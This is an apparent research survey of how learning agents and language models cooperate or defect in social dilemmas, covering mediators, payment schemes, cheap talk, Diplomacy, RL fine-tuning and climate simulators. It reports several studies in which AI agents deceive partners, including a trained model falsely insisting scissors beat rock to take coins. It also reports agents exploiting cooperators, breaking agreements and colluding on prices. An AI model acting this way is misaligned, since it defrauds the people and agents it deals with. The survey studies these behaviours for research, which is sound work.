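A mediator is a third party that follows a public plan to act for any player who asks it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan can be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 3 under the textbook payoffs by delegating too, and at most 1 otherwise. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects, which is the player's best reply.

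But delegating does not help against a partner who refuses to delegate and defects, because the player gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or defects itself. Both players refusing to delegate is therefore still an equilibrium, and a learner that starts there gets no reward signal to leave it.

The mediator also has to learn its plan if nobody writes one. Zhu and colleagues tested Ivanov and colleagues' method, in which the mediator learns to maximise total reward while the players learn selfishly. In the prisoner's dilemma, this method came second to DCL. A version that also had to respect the players' own incentives settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate value estimates, made while the other agents were still changing, misled the mediator.

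### Gifts and incentives without a contract

Payments do much less to promote cooperation when agents cannot promise them in advance. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) studies one-round games in which agents can give some reward away with each action. Whatever the others do, an agent gets more by taking the same action without the gift. Nobody therefore gives anything in any pure equilibrium, and the original equilibria are unchanged, so gifts do not make cooperation an equilibrium in the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

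In the stag hunt, the paper shows that the option to give enlarges the basin of attraction of the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag. Agents therefore reach this better outcome more often, even though they have stopped giving by the time they settle.

Other methods build the payments into the agents. In LIO, each agent learns how much to reward the others for what they do. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which makes cooperation attractive in the prisoner's dilemma if

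x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. With the LOLA payoffs, x has to be at least 1. If all the rewards grow tenfold, the dilemma is the same but x has to be at least 10.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when rewards change in this way during training. The method it proposes, DRIVE, does not fix the amounts that agents transfer. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and the difference then moves from one to the other. When one player exploits another in the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps their payoffs, so cooperation becomes the dominant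 choice at any scale of rewards.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the Coin Game and Harvest. The researchers then made rewards rise steadily, rise in steps, decay or oscillate. MATE kept its level of cooperation only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and LIO did so only in the four-agent Coin Game. In some other cases, MATE did worse than agents with no incentives. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero.

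An incentive scheme that works at one scale of rewards may therefore fail at another, even though the strategic problem is the same. DRIVE avoids this failure but depends on honest reports. A false reply can impose an undeserved penalty, and a defector that sends no report can avoid its own penalty for a time. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no lasting advantage, because it also gives up the benefits of the exchange. They don't prove that a selfish owner would choose to take part, and they note that DRIVE's guarantee about incentives doesn't ensure that learning converges.

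### The same mechanisms with language models

Reinforcement learners usually have to be built for one mechanism, which makes it difficult to compare mechanisms fairly. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by using six language models, which can read the rules of any game. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and did not train the models on the games, so the results concern the mechanisms more than the learning. The models played four social dilemmas against each other. Under the contract and mediator mechanisms, each player proposed a contract or mediator, and the players then voted on the proposals.

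In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' full history | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with partners' own past actions only | 0.32 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediators and contracts, so selection for selfish success favoured cooperation when the rules rewarded it. Without a mechanism, the same selection pushed payoffs even closer to zero.

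However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, including contracts. The stronger guarantee from Christoffersen and colleagues does not hold under these voting rules. The gains were also uneven. Under contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

Language models can also write contracts that no researcher specified in advance. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of identical models cross a board of coloured squares, paying for each step with a chip of the matching colour. Only one player started with red chips and only the other with blue, so they often needed each other's chips. Before moving, they could negotiate a contract about who would pay for which squares, or about sharing the points for reaching the goal. The models cooperated more with these contracts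 than with ordinary trading.

Enforcement differed by contract type. In one version, a separate language model turned the agreement into code, both players approved the code, and it made the transfers automatically. A player who had promised a chip it no longer held lost all its points. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. The contract theorem assumes perfect enforcement, which in this version depends on how well the model interprets the agreement.

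## Communication without binding promises

Contracts need someone to enforce them, but players without an enforcer can still send each other messages. Economists call these messages cheap talk if they are not binding and do not directly change anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can affect the outcome only by changing what the listener does.

Adding a message channel never removes a bad equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán explains that every equilibrium of the game without messages remains in a form called babbling, where the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither can gain by changing alone, so a training run that ends with the channel unused may have converged correctly.

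### What a promise is worth

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate carries no information. A partner's cooperation raises a player's payoff from 0 to 3 if the player cooperates and from 1 to 5 if the player defects, so every player wants its partner to cooperate, and honest and dishonest players would send the same promise. A player who believed the promise would still do best to defect. Zhu and colleagues note that, for this reason, even a binding promise fails if only one player makes it and attaches no conditions.

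A promise can help hunters cooperate in the stag hunt, even if it isn't binding. With the payoffs used earlier, a hunter should go for the stag only if its partner is more than 75% likely to do the same, and the partner's promise can give it that confidence. A hunter that promises to go for the stag and is believed earns 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. A hunter that plans to catch a hare gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to lie.

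How trustworthy a promise to hunt stag is depends on the exact payoffs. In the stag hunt that Geng and colleagues simulated, a hare hunter earns 2 if its partner hunts stag and 1 if not. An agent that plans to hunt hare would therefore gain by persuading its partner to hunt stag, so the promise is less trustworthy in this game.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles this second stag hunt. Suppose a player promises to cooperate, and its partner plays grim trigger if it believes the promise and always defects otherwise. At γ = 0.6, a player whose promise is believed averages 3 a round by keeping it and 2.6 by defecting. But a player who intends to defect also benefits from being believed, because it averages 2.6 instead of 1. At γ = 0.9, lying averages only 1.4, so a more patient player loses most of the incentive to lie.

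The deterrent in this example is the partner's memory, which could sustain cooperation without any communication. Talk can help the players settle on one of the many equilibria that memory makes possible. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reliable track records, reputation and extended conversation as other sources of credibility.

### Getting a language started

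Players who would all benefit from communicating may still fail to learn how. In Garrido-Merchán's simplest example, a speaker sees whether the world is in state A or B, which are equally likely, and a listener has to guess which. Both get 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. They average 0.5 without messages and 1 with a shared code of two symbols.

Let the speaker send the first symbol with probability 0.5 + s in state A and 0.5 − s in state B. Let the listener guess A with probability 0.5 + h after the first symbol and 0.5 − h after the second. Their average payoff is then

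0.5 + 2sh.

The speaker's reward for increasing s is proportional to h, and the listener's reward for increasing h is proportional to s. If both start at 0, neither agent has any reason to change, because the speaker gains nothing by sending meaningful messages to a listener that ignores them, and the listener gains nothing by responding to meaningless ones.

Small random differences give the learners only a weak signal to learn from. If s is 0.01, a listener that starts following the messages completely gains 0.01 a round. Single payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes about 2,500 rounds for the standard error of the listener's average payoff to fall to the size of that gain. Once s and h have the same sign, each pushes the other further from zero. If both are negative, the pair learns the same code with the symbols swapped, so agents from separate runs may learn incompatible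 languages.

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues gave speakers a bias towards sending informative messages and listeners a bias towards reacting to them. Agents with these biases learned more easily in a one-step game and performed better in a longer one.

To measure whether communication works, researchers have to check both that messages carry information and that they affect the agent receiving them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages revealed their own next action but had no effect on the other agent.

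### How far interests can diverge

In 1982, Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a speaker can credibly say when its interests only partly match the listener's. The speaker sees a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends a report to the listener, who then picks a number y. The listener loses (y − x)² and the speaker loses (y − x − b)², so the speaker wants y to be higher than the listener does by the bias b. If the listener took reports at face value, the speaker would inflate every one.

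Only coarse statements survive in equilibrium, such as "x is in the lower interval". The number of intervals can be at most the largest whole number N for which

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

Garrido-Merchán calculates that a bias b of 0.05 allows three intervals, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 allows only one, which is babbling. With b = 0.1, the dividing line is at x = 0.3, and the listener picks 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 would like the listener to pick 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either message. Adding more messages to the vocabulary would not let the speaker convey more information.

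Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether two independent learners without memory reach these equilibria. They used six possible values of x and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Most pairs converged to a Nash equilibrium, usually in under a million rounds. Messages conveyed less information as the bias grew. Except at very small biases, they typically conveyed as much as in the most informative or second most informative equilibrium. In this version of the game, babbling is the only equilibrium above a bias of 0.3. Independent learners can therefore develop a shared language, at least in a game this small.

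*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) makes it easier for communication to start by pairing a Q-learning speaker with a listener that has access to the speaker's current policy and immediately gives the best reply. If the speaker happens to use one message slightly more often for a particular value of x, the listener's choice after that message moves towards x, which raises the speaker's payoff and reinforces the pattern. With no bias and 21 values of x, speakers that began by babbling achieved at least 98% of the possible gain in all 1,000 runs.

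None reached 100%. Because some messages are random exploration, the listener responds cautiously, and the speaker learns to exaggerate in return. The pair can end up with a code that lumps extreme values together.

With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speakers never settled on a code. They kept inflating their reports and the listener kept adjusting, yet both sides earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the one-round game. So communication can be useful even when learning doesn't converge. Condorelli and Furlan's agents did converge under a bias, perhaps because their exploration faded to zero or because their listener also had to learn.

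Neural networks follow the same broad pattern. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) placed the speaker's and listener's targets on a circle and varied the angle between them from 0° (full agreement) to 180° (complete conflict). Over five seeds, communication shrank as the angle grew and was negligible from 120°. A rough calculation suggests why. If a player's loss is the angle by which the listener's choice misses that player's target, a random choice gives an average loss of 90°. If the speaker reveals everything, the listener can choose its own target, and the speaker's loss is the full angle between the two targets. Beyond 90°, the speaker would therefore do better to share nothing useful.

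### Negotiating over a pool of items

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known failure of communication between selfish learners. Two agents divided up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had private values for the items. They took turns proposing a division. Either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

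The researchers compared two channels. The first showed each agent the other's proposals. These are not cheap talk, because a proposal takes effect once the other agent accepts it. The second channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols and kept the proposals hidden. The table shows the share of the maximum joint reward, averaged over 20 seeds.

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
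|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial (each maximises the joint reward) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and the agents tried to take every item regardless of what the messages contained. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from the messages. It was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% for a baseline without the messages. For prosocial pairs, in which one agent had become the speaker and the other the listener, the figures were 26% and 81%.

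Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation seems necessary for language to emerge, but their agents had no memory of earlier games and could not punish a lie. They suspected that repeated play would make talk more credible. When Noukhovitch and colleagues returned to this game, they could not reproduce all of the earlier results, because the agent that moved first learned to hide its proposals. After they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents learned to communicate.

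Recognising its partner does not make an agent honest either. In another of Cao and colleagues' experiments, a selfish agent trained with ten partners, only one of them prosocial. With visible proposals, it took 81% of its maximum possible reward from the prosocial partner when partners were anonymous, and 96% when it could recognise them.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, but the rules don't bind them to their agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used the game in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* to study when keeping an agreement benefits a player.

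Their agents started from networks trained first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers froze these networks and added negotiation algorithms, which simulate the next turn under various possible agreements. Depending on the version, a pair of agents could either agree not to attack each other or agree on the exact moves both would make.

With binding agreements, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when they could agree on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times when they could agree only on peace. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break agreements whenever a simulation indicated that they would benefit. These agents won two to three times as often as those that always kept their agreements.

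Agents that refused to negotiate further with a violator reduced the violator's advantage, and sanctioning agents reduced it more. After a breach, a sanctioning agent chose moves to maximise its own chance of winning minus the violator's, so it would accept a drop of 2 percentage points in its own chance to lower the violator's by 5. When most players were sanctioning agents, violators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

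Kramár and colleagues also tuned a subtler violator to break its agreements only when the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate. Against six sanctioning agents, the best versions kept 99.7–99.8% of their agreements and won only 1.0–1.7% more often than their opponents. In the peace version, the agent broke its agreement at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted 101 turns. Punishment deters less near the end because less time remains to retaliate, which is also why a known last round undermines cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

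Sanctioning also disadvantages the agent that does it, however, so agents may be tempted to leave it to others, a problem called second-order free-riding. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, and they warn that agents that kept learning might stop sanctioning or start breaking agreements themselves. The researchers also wrote the rules for negotiating and punishing, and tuned only the timing of the breach. Their results show that punishment can make honesty more rewarding than breaking agreements, but not whether learning agents would discover this themselves.

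### Agents that already share a language

Language models avoid the start-up problem because they can already interpret promises. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes pairs of models that claimed shares of limited resources. Under competitive conditions, joint efficiency was 18.0% without talk and 63.2% with it. Silent pairs claimed more than the supply in about 80% of rounds, compared with about 30% for talking pairs. But talking pairs still reached the best joint result in just 33.0% of competitive rounds, compared with 7.5% for silent pairs. All the silent pairs consisted of two copies of the same model, so how the models were paired could explain part of the difference.

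Talk may have helped so much here because excessive claims hurt both sides, which gives each a reason to reveal its plans and listen. Firms that want to keep prices high face a harder problem, since each gains by making a promise the other believes and then breaking it. Condorelli and Furlan warn that algorithms may still learn to collude explicitly, even without an official communication channel. They point to evidence that bidders in American spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids to signal to rivals.

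In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), two language-model traders could exchange messages of up to 30 words in each of 200 periods. In one version, 71% of the messages proposed some form of coordination. Yet across four sets of runs, no message contained words such as "punish", "retaliate" or "cheat". The traders could have retaliated without announcing it, so the lack of threats does not prove that breaking a promise was safe.

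Other features of a game, like punishment, can help communication sustain cooperation. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) simulates populations in which agents interact only with their neighbours, which can itself favour cooperation. This arrangement and cheap talk together sustained cooperation even when agents made random errors, and cooperation was highest at an exploration rate above zero.

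Talk alone can change the outcome when players need to coordinate or share information and their interests are close enough that they benefit from being honest. When a player gains most by being believed and then breaking its promise, as in the prisoner's dilemma and often in Diplomacy, a promise helps only if other players will remember the breach and have a reason to punish it even at a loss to themselves.

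## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

The reinforcement learners described so far mostly began with random behaviour and had to discover cooperation for themselves. A large language model has already learned from human writing, which contains many promises, bargains and grudges, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. If inexperience were the main obstacle to cooperation, language models should keep cooperating when they start to learn from their own rewards.

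### Cooperation before any training in the game

Some language models cooperate often without reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, but others rarely do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People in one-round prisoner's dilemmas cooperate about 37% of the time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

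Part of this habit of cooperating is a reaction to the prompt's wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), open models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the prompt asked only for an action. With neutral labels, they no longer cooperated in every round. Asking the models to reason first also made them cooperate less, and one of the three then defected almost every time.

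### Ordinary training ends in greedy play

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three two-player games of ten rounds:

- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs are the textbook ones, but the prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game.
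- **Split No-Comm:** The players divide hats, books and balls, ten of each. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. They submit their claims at the same time. If they claim more of an item than there is, each gets a share in proportion to their claim.
- **Trust-and-Split:** The players divide ten coins under the same rule. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before they make their claims, and the game reveals both hands and both claims at the end of the round.

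In Trust-and-Split, the players do best if they report their hands truthfully and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins. The winner then gets 100 and the loser 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

A player with the losing hand who claims every coin gains 5 but reduces the other player's payoff by 50. If that claim would lead to greedy play forever, sharing honestly is the better choice as long as the discount factor γ is at least 5/27.5, or about 0.18. Piche and colleagues used γ = 0.96, so their agents gave future rewards more than enough weight to make cooperation worthwhile.

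Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model plays a group of games that start from the same random deal. GRPO makes a response more probable if the rewards that followed it were higher than in the group's other games. Each agent played against a copy of itself and learned only from its own rewards.

Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' average rewards started above 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and fell towards it. The starting level is weak evidence of how the models tended to play at first, because two players choosing at random would average 2.25.

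The Qwen models give better evidence than the Llama and Gemma models that training can destroy cooperation. In both splitting games, the Qwen models' rewards first rose above the greedy level and then fell back to it, so they abandoned cooperation after finding it. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play.

In Split No-Comm, agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even those worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands, but both players then claimed every coin whatever the messages contained, so honesty did not lower their rewards.

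Agents learned to deceive when doing so increased their reward. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed partner, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit its partner. It sometimes falsely insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The exploitation showed up in the average over three runs, and also in a single run against GPT-5 nano.

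### What Advantage Alignment changes

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that rewards helping a partner when the interaction has gone well so far. The agent played about half of its training games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows the average reward per round when the trained agents played copies of themselves.

| Game | Greedy play | Advantage Alignment | Best possible |
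|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | 127.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

The agents reached about 86% of the maximum welfare in Split No-Comm. Greedy play achieves 65%, so the method closed about three fifths of the gap between greedy play and the maximum.

These averages combine successful and failed runs. In each splitting game, two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of 50. The method therefore tends to either work well or fail completely. In the failed runs, the models' language also deteriorated until they often broke the required answer format.

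Success depended on combining several parts of the training method. Agents became greedy in all three games without the shaping term, and in Split No-Comm without the earlier versions as opponents. When the researchers stopped comparing games that began with the same deal, agents in Trust-and-Split averaged only 27.0, because luck with the hands obscured the effect of their choices.

The method also needed different settings for each game. If the shaping term was too strong, agents could increase that term by making their own results worse. When Piche and colleagues applied the Qwen settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. Separate tuning might have prevented this, but a method that needs such tuning can't be relied on to work the first time it is applied to a new model.

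The Advantage Alignment agents coped fairly well with selfish partners. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 against agents from ordinary training, which earned 30.0. In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new selfish agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate, which is much stronger evidence of deterrence than a test with a single forced defection.

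The evidence on unfamiliar partners is incomplete because agents trained with Advantage Alignment played only with copies from their own run. Training also requires the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards, although the finished agent needs neither. Duque and Aghajohari, who helped develop Advantage Alignment, also worked on this study, so it is not an independent answer to Lee and colleagues' failure to reproduce the method's earlier results.

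### Why a shared reward is no cure

A simpler remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. Against agents trained only on their own rewards, they earned 17.5 and their partners earned 50.6. They would have earned 27.5 if they had also been trained only on their own rewards.

These agents keep giving because a coin adds more to the total when it goes to the player who values it at 10, even if that player never gives anything back. A selfish agent paired with a cooperator earns less than 1 more than it would if both cooperated, while the cooperator earns about 32 less. A small private gain is therefore enough to undermine cooperation when agents have no way to punish selfishness. Advantage Alignment agents also exploited these cooperators somewhat, earning 44.9 to the cooperators'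 37.1.

Training on a shared reward also does not reliably create a general habit of cooperation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies. Every member received the same reward for the team's result on tasks such as programming and data analysis. They then tested the model at ten stages of training in games that were not used in training.

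In a public goods game, average contributions were 49% of the endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150, then recovered to about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97%. In a stag hunt that required six of eight players to choose stag, the share who did fell from 98% to 56%.

The model did not use more selfish language as cooperation declined. In the stag hunt, it increasingly justified its choices by citing the safety of the guaranteed payoff and uncertainty about what the others would do. Zarov and colleagues conclude that its cooperation had become more conditional on enforcement and on benefits within the game. However, this was a single training run, and contributions fluctuated too much to show a steady effect of training.

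### Shaping a partner, and penalties for exploitation

Piche and colleagues used shaping to produce reciprocity, but a language model can also use it to exploit a partner. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted SHAPER into an algorithm called ShapeLLM. ShapeLLM gives the agent a memory by including the last round's actions and a running count of each outcome in the prompt. The partner learns after every game of 20 rounds, while the shaper learns only after five such games, so the shaper's rewards reflect how its play changed the partner.

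The researchers used one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each. When one of them was replaced by a shaper, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10, averaged over five seeds. The shaper cooperated often enough early in training to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped. Their combined earnings were roughly double those of two ordinary learners, but the partner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

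An ablation confirmed that the extra information in the prompt was not enough to produce this result. The shaper also succeeded against partners whose initial probability of cooperating was about 75%, 50% or 25%.

The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, where a selfish shaper benefits when its partner hunts stag. Ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, with an average payoff of 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

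In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers obtained mutual cooperation only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that this outcome gave it the highest reward. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but cooperating while its partner defected would then have been an equilibrium. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in agents trained on summed rewards.

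In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, with penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming outsiders. The models first imitated expert play, which made them easier to exploit, but the reinforcement learning that followed corrected this.

Their partners followed fixed scripts, however, so the experiment did not involve two agents learning at once. Some or all of the penalties may also have had no effect, because GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, which cancels out any penalty that is equal for the whole group. Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem and say they calculated the exploitability penalty separately for each attempt, but their published algorithm subtracts the same total penalty from every attempt in the group.

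### Training on other tasks

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer. Models trained this way can be less cooperative in games they never trained on. *Corrupted by Reasoning* describes experiments, run between January and March 2025, in which groups of seven identical models played 15 rounds of a public goods game from prompts alone. In each round, each model could join a subgroup that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not.

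| Model | Type | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 |

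Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, so the amount of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. The two groups also differ in other parts of their training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by testing successive versions of the same models from seven open families: the base model, the version trained to imitate demonstrations, and the version that then received preference or reward training. Copies of each version played several social dilemmas for 200 rounds.

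When the prompt showed the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the final training stage. It fell even though a longer memory makes punishment easier in theory. Most of the difference between the base and final models arose before any preference or reward training.

The base models may not have been very cooperative to begin with. In a donation game where the prompt showed 40 rounds, they cooperated 53–54% of the time, close to the rate expected from random choice, whether the helper gave up a little or a lot relative to the benefit. With the most favourable payoffs, the rate was 16% after imitation and 12% after the final stage. Some of this drop may therefore reflect models learning to respond to the payoffs rather than losing a tendency to cooperate.

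### How far the results reach

None of these experiments trained any of the strongest models of late 2026 in a social dilemma. The models trained in the games had at most 8 billion parameters, and Zarov and colleagues say that even their 120-billion-parameter model is well below the frontier. More capable models might find cooperative strategies more easily, but they might also find better ways to exploit a partner.

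Tests suggest that the dilemma persists for stronger models that have not been trained in the game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the public goods game was the hardest for recent models, even though they knew how similar the other agents were to them. Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which are much closer to the late-2026 frontier. A model could either answer a question for a reward of 0.35 or uncover a hazard that threatened another agent, which reduced its own reward by k. Malenfant varied the model's share of the benefit from the team's success. With scripted partners, uncovering the hazard was worthwhile for the model only if its share was at least 0.35 + k.

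GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below this threshold and always paid when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the decisions where paying lowered its own reward, and Fable 5 in 98%, even though both always correctly identified which action would earn them more. When the models played every stage themselves, without scripted partners, Fable 5 uncovered the hazard in only 56% of cases when doing so was free, and never when it cost 0.40.

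## Simulations of whole economies and of climate policy

In the games discussed so far, the payoff table shows whether selfish play leaves everyone worse off. A simulated economy has no payoff table and may include growth rates, droughts, wages and taxes, so its designers can be wrong about whether it is a social dilemma. If it isn't one, the agents' results, good or bad, don't show whether they have learned to cooperate.

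### InvestESG and the price of anarchy

InvestESG, a simulator built by Hou and colleagues, models five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, the investors choose which companies to fund, and each company chooses what share of its capital to spend on mitigation, meaning measures that limit climate change. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought become more likely over time and destroy part of every company's capital. Mitigation by one company lowers the risk for all of them.

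*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* uses the price of anarchy to check whether this is a dilemma. The price of anarchy is the highest welfare any joint policy can reach, divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium reaches the highest possible welfare. The price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3 in the one-round prisoner's dilemma and 64/40 = 1.6 in the four-player public goods game.

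The ratio can exceed 1 even when no one is tempted to cheat. In the stag hunt it is 8/6, or 1.33, because one equilibrium is worse than the other. The ratio also doesn't predict how learners will behave. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma adds cooperative equilibria, but the ratio stays at 3 because permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

InvestESG is too complicated for an exact calculation, so the researchers estimated the price of anarchy from trained PPO agents. They compared selfish agents with agents whose investors earned a bonus for funding companies that mitigate. At the default settings, the bonus made almost no difference to total wealth or mitigation, even when it was so large that investors effectively ignored their profits. The estimated price of anarchy was close to 1, so there was no dilemma at these settings.

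The simulator's original definition of cooperation was also badly calibrated. Under that definition, a company cooperated if it spent 0.5% of its capital on mitigation. When every company did so, final total wealth was about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for selfish PPO agents.

### When mitigation becomes a dilemma

Whether a dilemma exists depends on how much each unit of spending reduces the risk. Leave the investors aside and suppose there is only one kind of climate event, which destroys a share L of each company's capital. A company with capital K that spends a share u on mitigation can expect to have

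(1 − u)(1 + g)(1 − PL)K

a year later, where g is the normal growth rate. The probability of an event in year t is

P = μt/(1 + λU) + P₀,

where U is all the mitigation spending so far, by every company, and λ is its effectiveness. The constant μ sets how fast the risk grows, and P₀ is the risk that no amount of mitigation can remove.

Now let one company spend a little when nobody has spent anything before. It loses some capital, but P falls, which protects its remaining capital and everyone else's. The private gradient is the effect on the company's own expected capital, and the social gradient is the effect on the total. With M identical companies, and after division by (1 + g)K, they are

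private: λμtKL − (1 − PL)

social: M × λμtKL − (1 − PL).

The cost is the same in both lines, but the social benefit is M times as large. The table uses five companies and sets 1 − PL to 0.9.

| λμtKL | Private gradient | Social gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | Mitigation is not worthwhile |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.6 | Social dilemma |
| 1.0 | +0.1 | +4.1 | Selfish companies mitigate |

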